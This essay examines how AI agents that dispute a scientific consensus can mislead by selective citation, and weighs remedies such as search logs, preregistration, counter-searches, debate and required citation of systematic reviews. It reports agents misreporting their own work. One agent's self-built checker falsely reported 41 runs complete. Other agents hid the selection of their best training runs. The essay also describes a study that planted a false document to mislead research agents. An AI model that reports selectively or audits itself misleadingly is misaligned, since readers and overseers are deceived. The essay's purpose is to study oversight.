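One case shows why an agent shouldn't audit its own work. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completion checker from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. The agent relied on the checker in later reviews. Similarly, an agent that forgot to search one database could check its work against its own list of completed searches and find nothing missing.

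The figure of 114 failed submissions is uncertain because it depends on the grading rule and the grader. A single failed criterion was enough to fail a submission. If passing 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. Results also varied greatly by agent, with GPT-6 Astra passing on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had.

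Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these errors. Similarly, finding a study in a search log doesn't show which query returned it or why the agent kept it.

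All this concerns experiments, and most of the defects were misreporting rather than selective citation. But agents also select which experimental results to present. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

Process records make this kind of selection easier to find. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an AI auditor could detect faults such as reporting only the best results in the output of two earlier research systems. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but that still left it wrong in about a quarter of cases.

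The arguing model shouldn't control the search log, because it could leave out searches just as it leaves out studies. A separate server could run every search and store the query, the time and the full list of results. This record would show whether the AI followed its protocol, but a user could still rehearse privately by running searches elsewhere before registering the protocol.

### Running many protocols and reporting them all

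Trying out searches privately before fixing the protocol matters less if the AI has to report many reasonable searches instead of one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tried this with data analysis. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs.

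Reviewing the reports one at a time didn't reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and most human reviewers agreed on 31 of the 40 they checked. But each agent had logged about 100 analyses before choosing one to report. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 analyses that had passed review and found that 71% showed a negative effect. Anyone can compare a reported result with this distribution.

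The m-value is twice the share of reasonable analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. For example, if 2% of reasonable analyses give an effect at least as large as the one reported, the m-value is 0.04. Running all the analyses for the immigration question cost about $100.

An auditor could do the same for a literature search by running every combination of reasonable databases, queries and inclusion rules. In the sixty-study example, most searches that returned ten studies would include zero, one or two that report harm. A search that included four of them would stand out. The AI would gain little by trying searches privately first, because readers would see the other searches too.

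Someone still has to decide which protocols are reasonable, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the agents and prompts they used. An unusual protocol can be the right one. If the injury takes ten years to appear, the few searches limited to long studies are better than the many that aren't. The AI should have to explain why its protocol is better, but readers shouldn't dismiss the protocol just because it is unusual.

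### Testing the case on new studies

A model can't choose a protocol to fit results that don't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues applied this idea to researchers who use a language model to label data and adjust the prompt until the labels support their claim. In their scheme, a researcher registers the prompt and the analysis, then runs them on the first suitable model released afterwards. In tests on 20 models and two tasks, the next model failed to reproduce the false result in about 73% of cases, so the scheme helped a good deal but failed to catch more than a quarter of the manipulated results.

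An AI arguing against a consensus could register its search protocol and then apply it to studies published afterward. Using existing studies that are newer than the model's training data would be quicker but less safe, because an agent with web access may already have read them.

A few new studies can provide stronger evidence than a long list of selected ones. The six studies that the AI picked from sixty favoured harm by only 1.8 to 1. If three of the next five studies of the substance report harm, those five favour harm by about 43 to 1 and raise the reader's belief in harm from 1% to about 30%. If none of the five reports harm, they favour safety by about 58 to 1.

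These figures assume that journals publish new studies regardless of their results. Waiting for new studies can also take years, and a neglected question may attract none, so this remedy might not help a dissenter who is correct and whose complaint is that nobody is doing the research.

### The cost, and finds that nobody planned

*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful for human researchers, but still recommends it. For AI work, checking seems to require only modest computing. The submissions in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours each to produce and 28 minutes to grade. The larger burden is probably the time experts need to write the protocol and settle disputes about what belongs in it.

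A strict protocol could also prevent discoveries. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that specifying everything in advance would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Nobody could have registered Claude Mythos Preview's route to the HAWK attack beforehand, but that attack didn't need a protocol because others could check it by running it. A claim that a substance is harmful can't be checked that way, so how the AI found its evidence matters much more.

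Guidance for human reviewers allows some changes to a protocol. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* accepts changes such as covering more years or broadening inclusion rules that proved too narrow. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, says reviewers may adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies available, but should not change it because of the studies' results. Each change and the reason for it can go in the log.

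An agent that comes across a surprising study should therefore be free to follow it up, as long as it reports the find as exploratory, meaning that the study suggests a hypothesis but doesn't test it. Suppose the agent finds a ten-year study that reports liver damage. It could then register a search for every other study of that length. If there are six and four report harm, those six favour harm by about 256 to 1 under the example's assumptions. The original study shouldn't count towards that figure, because its result prompted the search. If there are no other studies that long, the original is a good reason to run one.

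## Can a second model find what the first left out?

A protocol helps only if the arguing model followed one, and most AI-written cases against a consensus will be produced without one. A reader can still ask a different model to look for evidence against the case that the first model left out. This separate search, which a person can also do, is a counter-search, and it takes the place of the opposing lawyer in court.

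### How a counter-search works

A counter-search starts with a list of the claims that the conclusion depends on. Most of the hundreds of statements in a long report could be wrong without changing much. For the Grok paper, the list would include the claim that temperature changes before carbon dioxide does, but not the digression on future emissions scenarios. The list also has to include any conclusion that the report leaves readers to draw. A search for contrary studies can't refute "Six studies found harm," so the claim to test is that the substance is harmful. The model that made the argument shouldn't write the list, because it could leave out its weakest claim.

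A different model then searches for the strongest evidence against each claim. It should do this before seeing the report's references, since notes from an earlier search can narrow a new one. It also needs to record its queries and how many results it went through, so the judge can tell a quick search from a thorough one.

Next, the first model replies. The counter-searcher also chooses its evidence, and may choose badly. If it returns 44 studies that ended before the injury had time to appear, the first model should point this out in its reply. The first model may also have to concede a point and narrow its conclusion.

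Finally, a judge reads both sets of evidence and both arguments. The judge can be the reader, an expert or a third model.

Showing that a report left out something important is much easier than proving that it is complete. One strong missing study is enough to show the omission, but someone would have to examine the whole pool of studies to prove that nothing important is missing.

In the sixty-study example, the AI cited the only six studies that report harm, so any other study the counter-searcher finds is counterevidence. But one ordinary study has little effect. Each study that found no harm multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.44, so it would take about 13 such studies to undo the effect of the six on a reader who had taken them at face value. A published count of all sixty results would have a far larger effect than any one of those studies.

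If a second model finds no omitted evidence, that proves little, because its search may have missed some. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the report left out a strong contrary study, and the second model would find such a study 60% of the time. If the model finds nothing, the reader should lower that 50% only to about 29%. If the model's success rate were 20%, the reader should lower it to about 44%, and if it were 95%, to about 5%.

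The success rate therefore matters a great deal. Someone could measure it by deleting some studies from the reference list of a thorough published review and counting how often the counter-searcher finds them. A model that had memorized the review in training would score too high, so recent reviews would be better.

### When competition brings out the facts

Economists have studied whether opposed parties together reveal what each would hide alone. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gave the classic condition. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, everything is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A single party discloses everything only to a sceptical reader who knows what that party could have shown. The reader's scepticism and knowledge matter less when an opponent has the missing study and shows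 it.

A second model can fail to find what the first left out when both tailor their answers to please the same user, because both may omit evidence against that user's view. The ocean-heat paper's four AI reviewers may have had this problem.

It can also fail because the sender who wants the truth known doesn't have the evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most earlier work, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, assumes that informed senders all have the same information, whereas a counter-searcher has to find its evidence first.

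In the model that Kartik and colleagues study, each sender may or may not have evidence about a yes-or-no question. A sender who has evidence can show it or pretend to have none. If showing evidence takes no time, effort or money, adding a second sender doesn't change what the first one shows. If it does take some, each sender shows less when there is another, even when the two want opposite things. The reader can then be worse off with two opposed senders than with one.

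Adding a second sender can make the first less willing to share evidence. Suppose the reader puts the chance of harm at 50% if the first sender stays silent, and would put it at 60% after seeing that sender's study. The sender wants to raise the estimate, but will show the study only if it adds more than 6 points. With no second sender, the study adds 10 points, so the first sender shows it. With a second sender, the first, who believes 60% is right, expects the other's evidence to move the reader towards 60% anyway. If the first expects that evidence to bring the reader to 55%, showing the study adds only 5 points, so the first sender stays silent.

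The effect reverses, and an extra sender always helps the reader, when senders risk a penalty for hiding evidence, such as a fine if someone discovers it. A sender with a bad result expects the other sender's evidence to move the reader towards the truth, so it gains less by hiding the result and is less likely to find the risk worthwhile.

For AI systems, this suggests penalising omissions. If a counter-search finds a study that the first model opened but left out, the omission could count against the model in training, or against the authors when they submit the paper to a journal. But these results describe senders who weigh what they stand to gain and lose. A model that never found the study, or whose training doesn't penalise omissions, won't respond in the same way.

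### Would a different model look in different places?

If one counter-search misses a study 40% of the time, two that fail independently should both miss it 16% of the time. Using models from different companies seems a natural way to get that independence. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models differ in what they cite.

The researchers took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, a model saw thirty of the papers, drawn at random, and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts so that the models could not pick famous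 work. For comparison, they calculated the results they would expect if each model had chosen at random from the same thirty papers.

The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23 to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left 2 to 20 papers uncited, although each had been shown to it about 30 times. The models mostly favoured the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise, and preferences were nearly as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

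Mixing models therefore had a limited effect. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much more the reference lists overlapped than random lists would. Spreading the work evenly over all eleven models removed 28% of this excess overlap. The best mix, which used only the three models with the mildest preferences, removed about 45%. The best single model removed 40%, so combining models was only slightly better than choosing the right one.

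Agreement between models isn't necessarily a fault, because good judges should agree about which papers are good. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference when their choices were pooled, but this comparison is weak because one expert did 41 of the 53 completed tasks. The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied work. If a second model searching for counterevidence has the same preference, it could miss the same applied study that the first left out.

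The experiment covers a single topic, and the models chose from papers they were given, so it doesn't show what they would find by searching. Nobody asked them to argue against anything, either. Telling a model to look for contrary evidence may well change its choices more than switching to another company's model does, but this experiment can't show that.

In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the thirty papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. A counter-searcher should therefore list every relevant study it finds instead of choosing ten.

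### Searching again and reading again

A second search is useful only if it reaches evidence that the first one missed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small open model that checked 293 claims. Human annotators had already identified the relevant evidence for 228 of them. The model could search all of Wikipedia for two sets of claims and collections of archived web pages for a third.

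A single search found all the evidence for 54 of 66 Wikipedia claims in one set and 55 of 62 in the other. The researchers then tested two ways of following up. In the first, the model reviewed what it had, named a missing fact and searched for it. This completed the evidence for one more claim in total. In the second, the model planned up to three questions and followed up on any that were still open. This completed the evidence for two more claims in one Wikipedia set and three in the other, but lost it for one claim in each set. Neither method improved accuracy by more than the chance variation between two runs of the same method.

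The web pages left much more room for improvement. For 39 claims, the collections held every page the annotators cited. The single search found all of those pages for only nine of these claims, and gave them all to the judge for only six. The follow-up searches didn't complete the judge's evidence for any of the other 33.

An agent that planned its own searches did even worse. It found the complete evidence for 48 and 50 of the Wikipedia claims, but the evidence it finally gave the judge was complete for only 43 and 42. A counter-searcher can likewise find the decisive study and then leave it out of its summary.

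The model had only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than current research agents have, so stronger models would probably get more from a second attempt. The follow-up questions were also about missing facts rather than evidence against the claim. A counter-search starts from the opposite position, which should produce more varied queries. Still, telling a model to search again evidently doesn't guarantee that it will find anything new.

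The second model may also be misled by the same source as the first. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added a single document supporting a false conclusion to the material that research agents could search. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of their reports, and in none when the document was absent. As one remedy, the researchers had another agent search for evidence on each claim in the finished report and correct what it found to be wrong. This reduced the number of false conclusions but didn't eliminate them.

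The checking agent ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the report, and the collection it searched still contained the false document. A different model with other sources might have done better, since five models with web search had each identified every false document as misleading when asked about it directly. That result isn't a fair measure of how well models spot falsehoods, because the researchers had revised any document that one of the five accepted and dropped it if revision didn't help. But it does show that agents can adopt a false conclusion that a direct question would have exposed. A counter-searcher should therefore check one narrow claim at a time instead of reviewing the whole report.

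The documents in a selectively cited report are all true, so a checker that looks for false ones would find nothing to correct. A model that only rereads the report and its sources can't learn what the 54 missing studies found. Adding more models doesn't solve this. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that panels of models mostly stayed misled when they voted on or reviewed the same truthful but slanted material. So when an author says that three AI reviewers approved a paper, it matters whether any of them searched for evidence beyond it.

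### What people do with two sides

Even a successful counter-search helps only if the judge uses both sets of evidence well. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared people who heard two sides with people who heard one. Of the 68 American judges, half held mainstream views on Covid-19 and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

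In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, argued for and against the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In the other condition, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it defended the correct side about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions. The table shows how often judges had the right answer before and after the sessions.

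| Judges' prior views | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both sceptics and judges with mainstream views about 7 points more accurate. The single adviser made judges with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. For sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points between debate and the single adviser could be due to chance.

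In 76 sessions, a judge with mainstream views started with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. A reader who accepts a correct consensus and then reads a persuasive AI report against it is in a similar position.

A single adviser can sometimes be a better choice than debate. By the paper's figures, judges with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have beaten debate, if judges had responded to it in the same way. A good model may well be right that often on everyday questions, but an AI that argues against what most experts believe probably isn't, so hearing the other side should be worth the trouble.

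The debates came after the single-adviser sessions, and the researchers chose 51 of the original judges for them, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged the first time. These judges were more practised and perhaps more careful, which could account for some of debate's advantage. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than that of all judges before the single-adviser sessions, so they didn't simply know more about Covid-19.

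The conference version, by Rahman and colleagues, also includes climate claims and puts debate 4 to 10% ahead across the two subjects. Other research on debate has had mixed results. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about experiments with code and logic problems, debate has had some of its better results when the judge lacks evidence that the debaters have. A reader with only a one-sided report also lacks such evidence.

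The researchers collected sources for both sides beforehand and gave them to the models, so none of this tests whether a second model would find the missing evidence. They tested only the last step of a counter-search, and even then judges were wrong about 30% of the time.

### What models do with two sides

A model would be a cheaper judge than a person, but models often pick a side when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested model judges on 150 claims that an existing fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges saw the evidence on both sides and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Their instructions included detailed guidance on when to answer "conflicting", a rule against reducing such cases to one side, and three examples.

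A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, still gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the claims. Four other models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48%. Searching for more evidence could not have fixed these errors, because the judges already had the evidence for both sides.

Some of these errors may be defensible. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96, and many doctors would probably say the same about such a general claim. Xu began an independent check of the dataset's labels but didn't complete it, so the true error rate is uncertain.

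Asking separately whether the evidence is materially two-sided may help. Xu put this question to the judges in a new conversation. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to use, and those two classified the evidence as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked one side. They could often detect the conflict, but it hadn't affected their verdicts. A system could ask this question first and send two-sided cases to a person.

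Pavlíček and colleagues also found that complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. They ran a version of their test with very small collections, where a single search nearly always found everything. Their system made 62 errors on claims that had evidence, and in 56 of them the judge had received all of it. Some of those errors came from automatic rules that overrode the judge's verdict, but many came from the judge itself.

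Using several judges doesn't fully solve this either. When ten models from eight families read identical evidence, at least seven reached no verdict on the same 26 of 215 claims that the annotators considered settled. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence was complete, so the models may sometimes have been right to withhold a verdict. But the models' errors, like their choices of papers, don't seem to be independent.

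### The risk of false balance

A second model told to find contrary studies will nearly always find some. Sixty studies of a safe substance should include about six that report harm, and sixty studies of a harmful one should include about 24 that don't. Since contrary studies exist whichever side is right, finding a few barely changes the odds in favor of either side.

Showing equal numbers of studies from each side can be seriously misleading. Suppose the substance is safe, the AI cites the six of its sixty studies that report harm, and the counter-searcher answers with six that found none. One in ten studies of a safe substance should report harm, so an even split is much closer to what a harmful substance would produce. A judge who took the twelve studies for a random sample would think that result about 360 times more likely if the substance were harmful, and would go from a 1% belief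 in harm to about 78%. After seeing all sixty studies, the same judge should be almost certain that the substance is safe.

In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study how to keep two opposed advocates from misleading a reader who averages the findings they show. In their example, a fifth of all findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high average and shows 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows 4s. If they show equal numbers of findings, the reader arrives at 6.5.

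Cao and Sun propose giving advocates equal opportunities instead of equal space. Each advocate gets half of the findings and one display slot for each finding, and the slot stays empty if the advocate withholds that finding. The advocate for a high average has 9s for a fifth of its slots, and the other has 4s for four fifths, so the reader sees 20% 9s and 80% 4s, which average 5. This works only if advocates can't transfer the weight of an empty slot to a finding they prefer. If they can, the average returns to 6.5.

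With the sixty studies, each side would get thirty at random, of which about three would report harm. The side arguing for harm would show its three, and the side arguing for safety would show its 27. A judge who took the thirty studies shown at face value would favour safety by about 15 million to 1, even though both sides had hidden everything that didn't suit them. Dividing the studies this way requires a list of the whole pool, which a counter-searcher seldom has. Without one, it can at least report how many studies it found on each side, including those that support the original case.

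Extra material can lead a judge to give a verdict even when none of it settles the question. Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 Wikipedia claims in their test that annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence. The system correctly declined to decide on 49 of them when it used the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, but on only 14 when it had all of Wikipedia available. Nearly all of its errors were verdicts that the evidence supported or refuted the claim. A second model searching for counterevidence could have the same effect if it returns loosely related studies.

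The opposite error is to call everything disputed. In one of the remedies Xu tried, judges broke the decision into smaller parts. They gave fewer one-sided verdicts, but partly because they labelled evidence as conflicting when it pointed one way. A judge that does this would make a consensus look contested as soon as someone produced a contrary paper.

To avoid this, the counter-searcher has to be free to report that it found nothing strong. Anyone who trains or pays it shouldn't reward it for the number of objections it raises. An auditor could also run the same counter-search against settled claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, to see how strong the results look when there is little to find. If the evidence against the AI's case looks no stronger than that, the judge should give it little weight.

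How hard the model had to search for sources is also informative. Rahman and colleagues easily found sources for the true side of each claim, but finding sources for the false side often required searching unreliable sites or looking through lower-ranked results. The judges saw only the finished arguments, with citations on both sides. Without a record of the searches, they had no way to know that one side's sources had been much harder to find.

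Evidence against a mistaken consensus can also be hard to find, however, so difficulty finding evidence doesn't prove a claim wrong. When an AI disputes a consensus, the second model searches for evidence supporting the majority view and usually has far more to cite. In the beta-amyloid case, though, nearly all of the 200 supporting articles repeated the same few findings. A judge should therefore ask both sides which data their sources rest on, and count each set of data once.

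## Should an AI that disputes a consensus have to cite systematic reviews?

A counter-searcher without a list of all the studies on a question may end up answering six picked studies with six more. But for many medical questions, and some others, the authors of a systematic review have already compiled such a list. A journal or an AI developer could therefore require any dissenting case to do the following:

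1. Cite the most recent systematic reviews on its question, whichever side they support.
2. Say what each review concludes.
3. Explain, study by study, where it departs from them.

In the third step, the AI compares the studies in its case with those in the reviews. It gives a reason for leaving out or discounting any study that a review includes. If it cites a study that the reviews don't include, it says whether the study is too new, didn't meet the inclusion criteria or was missed by the reviewers' search. One reason can cover many studies, such as "these 44 ended within a year". Under this rule, the AI has to cite the reviews and answer them, but it can still reject all their conclusions.

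### What a reader could check

The reviewers chose their studies without knowing what the AI would argue. Suppose a two-year-old review covers 48 of the sixty studies, and that five of those 48 found harm and 43 didn't. The AI cites those five and a sixth, newer one. A reader who compares the two lists can see that the AI left out the other 43. Under the example's assumptions, the 48 studies together favour safety by about 180 billion to one. A reader who knows no toxicology could find the omission by matching titles, and so could a program.

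Readers can't tell from an AI's reference list alone which studies it left out, but they can find them by comparing the list with a systematic review's. The AI then has to give a reason for each omission, which readers can check. For example, if it says it left out 43 studies because they were too short, readers can look up how long the six it cited lasted.

### What happened when medical journals tried it

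Medical journals have long asked for something similar from people who report clinical trials, who can make a new result look more convincing by discussing only the earlier trials that support it. In *Reports of randomised control trials …*, Clarke, Chalmers and colleagues (2024) describe 25 years of checking whether trial reports avoid this. They read all 175 reports of randomised trials published in May of six different years in five leading journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

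| Trial reports that | May 1997 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a systematic review in the introduction | 3 of 26 | 21 of 34 |
| Mention one in the discussion | 6 of 26 | 18 of 34 |
| Add the new result to an updated review | 2 of 26 | 1 of 34 |

Authors became much more likely to mention a review, but not much more likely to add their new result to one, which would show readers where the evidence now stands. The samples are small, and Clarke and colleagues can't tell whether authors have accepted the principle or just have more reviews to cite.

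*The Lancet* went further than most journals. Testing Treatments' *Instructions to authors to put research in context* quotes its 2010 instruction that all research reports set their results in "the totality of evidence". Under The Lancet's *Information for Authors* (2024), every research paper must include a panel in which the authors state which databases they searched, with what terms and dates, what they included, and how good that evidence was. Editors use the panel when they first assess a paper, and peer reviewers have to check its accuracy. However, the panel can't contain references, so a reader can't compare it with the paper's reference list. The journal invites authors to cite a recent systematic review or carry out their own, but doesn't require it.

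Requiring authors to cite systematic reviews may not change much by itself. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 4,003 trials on questions that a Cochrane review had covered at least two years earlier, so every author had something to cite. The share citing any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021. But over the whole period, the share was 61.3% in journals that explicitly required such citations and 56% in journals that didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Only 142 trials appeared in journals with the requirement, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Jia and colleagues suspect that the journals didn't enforce the requirement.

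They also found that industry-funded trials, whose authors had the clearest interest in the result, cited a review less often than trials with other outside funding (44.8% compared with 64%).

Both studies suggest that a rule for AI should put more emphasis on answering a review than on citing it. Jia and colleagues counted citations made for any purpose, a standard an AI could easily meet by naming a review in its first paragraph and then ignoring it. Someone also has to check compliance. Adding a new result to an old review used to be a serious burden for trial authors, but Clarke and colleagues point out that anyone can now download the data files behind Cochrane's reviews. An AI that disputes a pooled result therefore has little excuse for not recalculating it.

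### Old reviews, different rules and too many to cite

A review describes the evidence up to the day its search ended. *Experts call for change in the research system underpinning healthcare*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, says reviewers spend so long investigating and excluding untrustworthy trials that their reviews are often years out of date. An AI could update a review by rerunning its published search from the date it stopped. Because the reviewers wrote the queries, the AI would have little room to choose which studies to include. In the example, the new search should return the one study the AI cited, which found harm, and eleven that found none.

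Careful reviews of the same question can also disagree because they include different studies. For example, a review of all sixty studies favours safety, while one that excludes the 44 short no-harm studies favours harm. An AI that cites only the second review to dispute the consensus is still citing selectively, but among reviews rather than individual studies.

An AI that disputes a consensus often has many systematic reviews to choose from. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research methods, argued in 2016 that researchers were mass-producing unnecessary and misleading reviews. According to Retraction Watch's *We have an epidemic of deeply flawed meta-analyses, says John Ioannidis*, he found that the numbers of systematic reviews and of meta-analyses had each grown by more than 2,500% since 1991. In KQED's *Reviews of Medical Studies May Be Tainted by Funders' Influence*,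 he gives the example of antidepressants for major depression, which were the subject of 185 meta-analyses in seven years. About 80% of these had funding from the drugs' manufacturers or another conflict of interest involving those companies. Production has not slowed since, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, quotes an estimate of nearly 80 new systematic reviews a day.

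Even meta-analyses omit some earlier reviews on the same topic. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* describes a 2015 analysis by Helfer and colleagues of 52 meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Most cited at least one recent predecessor, but together they cited only about two thirds of the earlier reviews on their topics.

Few people would read a response to 185 reviews. But most of those reviews must pool many of the same trials, so an AI could list each trial once and mark which reviews include it. This would be more useful than a list of reviews, because readers could see which trials are in every review and which are only in the favourable ones.

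### The ivermectin reviews

Ivermectin is a drug for parasitic worms that some doctors promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. In 2021, the World Health Organization advised against using it for that purpose outside clinical trials, so arguing for it meant disputing the consensus. Unusually for a dissenting view, several systematic reviews supported it. *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, a later meta-analysis, compares four of those reviews.

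| Review | Finding on deaths | The reviewers' own view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Padhy and colleagues | Fewer with ivermectin | Very low quality |
| Kow and colleagues | Fewer, as a preliminary finding | Four of six trials at high risk of bias |
| Cruciani and colleagues | Fewer in severe cases only | Very low quality |
| Roman and colleagues | No reduction | Low or very low quality |

Andrew Hill and his team produced another favourable meta-analysis. The editor who accepted it recalls in a blog post for NEJM (2022) that the effect on survival in the final version was 56% and highly significant.

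Many of the favourable reviews relied on the same Egyptian trial, by Elgazzar and colleagues. It was one of the largest at the time and, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, reported that ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90%. The trial had appeared only on Research Square, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The site withdrew it on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and data anomalies.

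The effect of removing the Elgazzar trial on pooled results varied. In *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19* (2021), Cruciani and colleagues found that the death rate among severely ill patients was 17 percentage points lower with ivermectin. Without the trial, the reduction was still 14 points, but the 95% confidence interval then ran from 30 points lower to 2 points higher, so chance could explain the difference.

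Hill offered to retract his paper and published a new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), which sorted the trials by quality. In the suspect trial, the risk of death with ivermectin was 0.08 times the risk without it. In the trials with a low risk of bias, the ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.66), or practically no difference. The apparent benefit therefore came largely from poor studies, and the withdrawn trial was not the only problem. The interval is wide, though, so the good trials don't provide evidence of a benefit but don't rule one out.

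The trials of ivermectin for preventing infection followed a similar pattern. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* found four trials. Three reported large benefits, but one of these was Elgazzar's and the other two were at high risk of bias. In the fourth and best trial, 14.6% of people on ivermectin caught the virus, compared with 13.7% of those on vitamin C, although fewer people in the ivermectin group had symptoms.

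Kory and colleagues defended their review's conclusion in a way that the cite-and-answer rule would prohibit. They reanalysed their data without the withdrawn trial and said the results had barely changed. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they had also added three new studies and dropped another without saying so. Dropping that study was reasonable, but readers who thought the reanalysis showed the effect of removing the withdrawn trial were seeing the combined effect of five changes.

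The rule would have helped someone who read an AI's case for ivermectin that summer. The AI would have had to cite Roman's review along with the favourable ones, and from late July it would also have had to address a Cochrane review. Alberta Health Services' *Ivermectin in treatment and prevention rapid review* reports that the Cochrane review concluded the reliable evidence didn't support using the drug outside trials. Comparing the reviews' lists of trials would have shown how heavily the favourable reviews relied on a few of them. But it could not have shown that one of those trials had bad data, because someone had to examine the data to find that out.

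Recency is also an unreliable guide. Cruciani explains in a *Correction* that when his team submitted their review in August 2021, they didn't know that Research Square had withdrawn the Elgazzar trial the month before. An AI that cited only the newest review would have chosen theirs over Cochrane's. The AI should therefore cite all the recent reviews and, on the day it writes, check for retractions of the studies they include.

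### Can appraisal tools pick out the good reviews?

AMSTAR 2, a checklist of 16 questions about how reviewers worked, could help a reader or an AI decide which reviews deserve most weight. Seven of the questions are critical, including whether the reviewers wrote a protocol first, searched thoroughly, and listed the studies they excluded, with reasons. A review with more than one critical flaw gets the lowest of four ratings.

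Reviewers use GRADE to rate the evidence rather than the review, giving each outcome a certainty of high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias in the trials, conflicting results or too few patients. An AI that reported Padhy's finding of fewer deaths without saying that the evidence was "very low quality" would be misdescribing its source, and an ordinary citation check could reveal the omission.

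Neither AMSTAR 2 nor GRADE would have settled the ivermectin dispute. One favourable review in 2021 had a protocol, searched in every language, recorded why it excluded studies, and had two people judge each trial's risk of bias. It pooled 15 trials, including Elgazzar's, and concluded with moderate certainty that ivermectin cut deaths by 62%. AMSTAR 2 assesses a review's methods, but good methods can still give a wrong answer when the data are bad. GRADE depends on judgement, which is why this team rated the certainty "moderate" while Cruciani's and Roman's teams rated it "low" or "very low" using many of the same trials.

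A strict tool can also give nearly every review a poor rating. *Quality of randomized controlled trials and systematic reviews in pediatric surgery* used a similar tool, ROBIS, on 289 reviews of children's surgery and rated 96% of them at high risk of bias. Only 27% had a registered protocol. These ratings are probably fair, but they would let an AI dismiss almost any review that contradicted its argument. An AI that rejects a review for its poor rating should have to publish the ratings of the reviews it accepts.

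### Does the rule favour the consensus?

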